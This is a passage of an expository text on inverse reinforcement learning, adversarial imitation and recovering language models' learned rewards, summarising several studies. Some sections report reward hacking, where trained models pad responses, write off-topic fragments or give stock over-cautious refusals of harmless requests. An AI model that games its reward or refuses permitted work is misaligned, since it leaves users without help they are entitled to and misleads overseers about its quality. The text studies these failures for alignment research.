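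This reward becomes uninformative when imitation succeeds. Let p_E be the share of the expert's steps that consist of a given action in a given state, and p_L the learner's share. The classifier outputs D, its estimate of the probability that such a step came from the expert. For each kind of step, training maximises

p_E log D + p_L log(1 − D).

The derivative, p_E/D − p_L/(1 − D), is zero when

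D = p_E/(p_E + p_L).

A perfect imitator has p_L = p_E, so D is 1/2 for every step the expert takes. If the reward is log D, each of these steps has a reward of −0.69. The formula does not determine D for steps that neither the imitator nor the expert takes.

Before that point, the reward depends on the learner as much as on the expert. Suppose the expert is a courier who takes the hill road on 70 per cent of days and the river road on the rest, while the learner takes each road half the time. The reward is then −0.54 for the hill road and −0.98 for the river road. If the learner instead takes the hill road 90 per cent of the time, the rewards become −0.83 and −0.29. The river road now has the higher reward, although the courier's habits have not changed.

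Ho and Ermon derived their method from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) explains that the method is equivalent to inferring a reward and then optimising it. But the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class it as IRL, because the method does not recover the reward function. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) likewise warns that the learned rewards may not correspond to a true reward.

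### A reward meant to transfer

Adversarial IRL changes the classifier so that some information survives. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build the learner's own action probability π(a | s) into it:

D = e^f/(e^f + π(a | s)).

Training adjusts the score f. When the learner imitates perfectly, D is again 1/2, which now means f = log π(a | s). For the courier's two roads, f is ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20. This difference of 0.85 remains after training, whereas ordinary adversarial imitation would erase it.

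Separating this score into a reward and a shaping term requires deterministic outcomes, a reward that depends only on the state, and states that are sufficiently connected. The connection requirement fails, for example, if a courier always alternates between depots and customers. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 9 at every depot and a penalty of 10 at every customer then cancel out, so no one can tell from the courier's behaviour whether the reward includes them.

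Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to go round a wall to reach a goal, and they then moved the wall. In the other, a four-legged robot called an ant had to walk after they shortened and disabled its front legs. Only the agent trained on a state-only reward consistently reached the goal after the wall moved. Rewards that could also depend on the action drew the agent along the old, now blocked path. On the disabled ant, a policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3, while a policy learned by adversarial imitation and transferred unchanged scored −58.8.

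Later work found that the problem persists. According to *oIRL* (2020), learned rewards are usually heavily entangled with the environment they come from, and adversarial methods have only partly reduced this. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) reports that a reward learned from ants with some legs disabled transfers poorly to an ant with others disabled because the ants pass through different states. It proposes basing the reward on the torso, which moves in much the same way in all of them, but this is another assumption about what the reward depends on.

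### Fine-tuning language models on demonstrations

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, an overview by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), treats this as direct imitation. This method is a form of next-value prediction and produces no separate reward.

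An inspector can still compute one. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, fine-tuning on demonstrations is equivalent to a form of IRL. The logarithm of each token's probability equals that token's reward plus a shaping term. When we add these up over a whole response y to a prompt x, all the potentials cancel except the prompt's:

log π(y | x) = total reward of y − V(x),

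where V(x) depends only on the prompt. The probabilities therefore fix how much better one response is than another to the same prompt. They don't fix how the reward is divided among the tokens, or how responses to different prompts compare.

This ambiguity is smaller than in the room example, where visiting L could seem rewarding or unpleasant. But the calculation assumes that the demonstrators are maximum-entropy agents, so it treats their systematic mistakes as preferences. The computed reward also contains only information already in the model's probabilities, so it is no easier to read than those probabilities.

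### Learning a reward and a policy together

Joint learning trains a separate reward network. Zeng and colleagues describe a version in which the policy maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. If κ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for a reward r is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/κ).

The method looks for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable.

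Such a reward describes how the demonstrations differ from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, one polite and one curt, and demonstrators choose the polite one 80 per cent of the time. If the reference model chooses each half the time and κ = 1, the polite reply's reward must exceed the curt reply's by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the reference model already chooses the polite reply 80 per cent of the time, the two rewards are equal, so someone who inspected only the rewards would not see that the demonstrators prefer politeness.

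In practice, training alternates between two steps. The first trains the reward to score each demonstration above the model's own response to the same prompt. The second trains the model on that reward. Zeng and colleagues suggest a logistic loss for the first step, because a simple difference in scores could grow without limit. But the logistic loss has the same problem as adversarial imitation. If the model's responses matched the demonstrations perfectly, neither group could score higher on average, and the loss would be lowest when all responses to a prompt had the same reward.

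Stopping early avoids this, and the method can still improve behaviour. Zeng and colleagues used it to train a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral for two rounds on UltraChat, a collection of demonstration dialogues. The average score on MT-Bench, a test with 80 multi-turn questions, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after the first round and 6.60 after the second. A related method with no separate reward reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two. These scores measure the quality of the responses, not whether the reward matches what the demonstrators value.

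Adversarial rewards remain in use for reasoning models. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the only reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is one of the reference answers. If training succeeded completely, this judge too would do no better than chance at telling the model's answers from the reference answers.

### Recovering a language model's reward

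Researchers can test IRL more strictly on language models than on people, because they can train a model on a known reward and then try to recover that reward from its responses.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) recovered rewards from two small Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, which they had trained to avoid toxic language. The rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with accuracies of 84 and 89 per cent. For the smaller model, they saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the training process. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well but assigned quite different values. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones.

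Some of this variation is harmless, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change which response scores higher. All 60 rewards come from a single run, so they show how the hypothesis changed during training, but not how much separate runs would differ.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They used models of up to 8 billion parameters and compared responses from before and after the models were trained to be less toxic. The reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the language model itself, and each pair of responses makes some weights more probable and others less. Over five rounds of data, the distribution for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model narrowed steadily.

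The early ambiguity mattered when Bou and colleagues used the rewards to train models. A model trained on the average reward from the first round wrote repetitive, off-topic fragments and ended up more toxic than models trained on later rewards. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. Training on rewards from the later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward did.

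A narrower distribution does not prove that the reward is correct, because the true reward may not be a weighted sum of the chosen features. Dividing the data into rounds adds no information, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same result for one large batch as for five small ones.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, report the most detailed comparison with known rewards. They trained Llama-2-7B on five reward models. To recover each reward, they then trained a new network to pick out the trained model's response from a group of responses otherwise written by the original model. The recovered and known rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 and agreed on which of two responses was better in 84 to 88 per cent of cases. New models trained on the recovered rewards won 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons with the models they were meant to reproduce, where 50 per cent would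 mean equal quality.

Beigi and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds, which set the random choices made in training, and the correlations with the known reward hardly varied. The recovered rewards could still differ from one another, because two rewards that each correlate at 0.87 with the known reward could correlate with each other at only about 0.51.

Agreement between runs is the closest practical counterpart to settling on one hypothesis. Every training run ends with fixed weights, but only because engineers stop it, and more data or another seed might have produced a different reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) compares rewards inferred from the decisions of 52 people. With one family of adversarial methods, the accuracy of the predicted decisions varied by at most 0.005 across three seeds,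 yet the rewards from two of the seeds correlated at only 0.798. Rewards from two different methods correlated at 0.784 with one seed and 0.764 with the other, so changing the seed altered the reward almost as much as changing the method. Some of the difference may be harmless shaping, which a plain correlation does not remove.

### Explicit but not readable

A reward network counts as an explicit hypothesis in learning theory, but nobody can learn much by reading its weights. The route reward that Rawat and Rust describe, for example, has 360 million parameters. The formulas in an earlier section are readable because they limit what a goal can express, and a designer can similarly limit a reward network's inputs.

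In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) let the reward depend on only eight properties of a response: its helpfulness, harmlessness, length and share of each of five topics. They train one classifier on demonstrations for adults and another on demonstrations for children. Each classifier learns to separate the demonstrations from the model's responses using these properties, their squares and their products, which gives it 44 coefficients and a constant.

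The coefficients exposed a flaw in both classifiers, which gave higher scores to longer responses. For adults, lengthening a response from 574 to 1,480 tokens would multiply the classifier's odds that it was a demonstration by about ten, if the terms multiplying length by other properties stayed the same. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on this fixed reward, its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end of training, the classifier nearly always scored the model's responses above real demonstrations.

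Retraining the classifier during the process largely fixed this. Responses stayed near 648 tokens, and a judge model preferred them to the original model's responses in 85.8 per cent of decided comparisons, against 58.1 per cent with the fixed reward. But the retrained classifier could barely tell the model's responses from demonstrations, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that its signal must weaken as the two become more alike. Retraining therefore improved behaviour, but an inspector could learn more about what distinguishes a good response from the fixed reward, even though it was easy to exploit. Two of the eight properties, helpfulness and harmlessness, are also harder to interpret than their names suggest, because another language model scores them.

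Beigi and colleagues try to make an unrestricted reward network readable after training. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the reward network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because the reward network's last step is linear, each active feature raises or lowers the score by a definite amount. GPT-4o then labels each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

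Researchers looked for the features behind reward hacking by finding those that contributed unusually much to the scores of known bad responses. For a reward that favoured length, they found 22, with labels such as restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. For one that favoured excessive caution, they found 19, including stock refusals and hedging. When a hacked response was paired at random with a normal one, the summed contribution of these features was larger for the hacked response 86 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of hacking.

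Changing the reward provided stronger evidence that the features matter. When Beigi and colleagues penalised the features linked to excessive caution and retrained the model, it refused 8.2 per cent of harmless requests, down from 23.4 per cent, and still refused harmful ones about as often. However, the method requires roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so an inspector must already know what to look for. A feature with a plausible label may also respond to other things.

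The distribution over rewards in Bou and colleagues' work also shows an inspector where the learned reward is unreliable. Its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the linear model, in which extreme feature values automatically produce uncertain scores. The uncertainty is still a useful warning, but it does not show what the reward favours.

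A learner can also write the reward as ordinary code. In Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues' *GRACE* (2025), a language model proposes reward programs, and an evolutionary search keeps and revises those that best explain the expert's behaviour. The method produced accurate rewards for simulated robots, grid worlds and phone apps. An inspector can read such a program and run it on chosen cases. Inspection works best when the program can directly measure what matters, such as a robot's position. A program that had to score helpfulness would probably need to call a neural network, which the inspector would also have to interpret.
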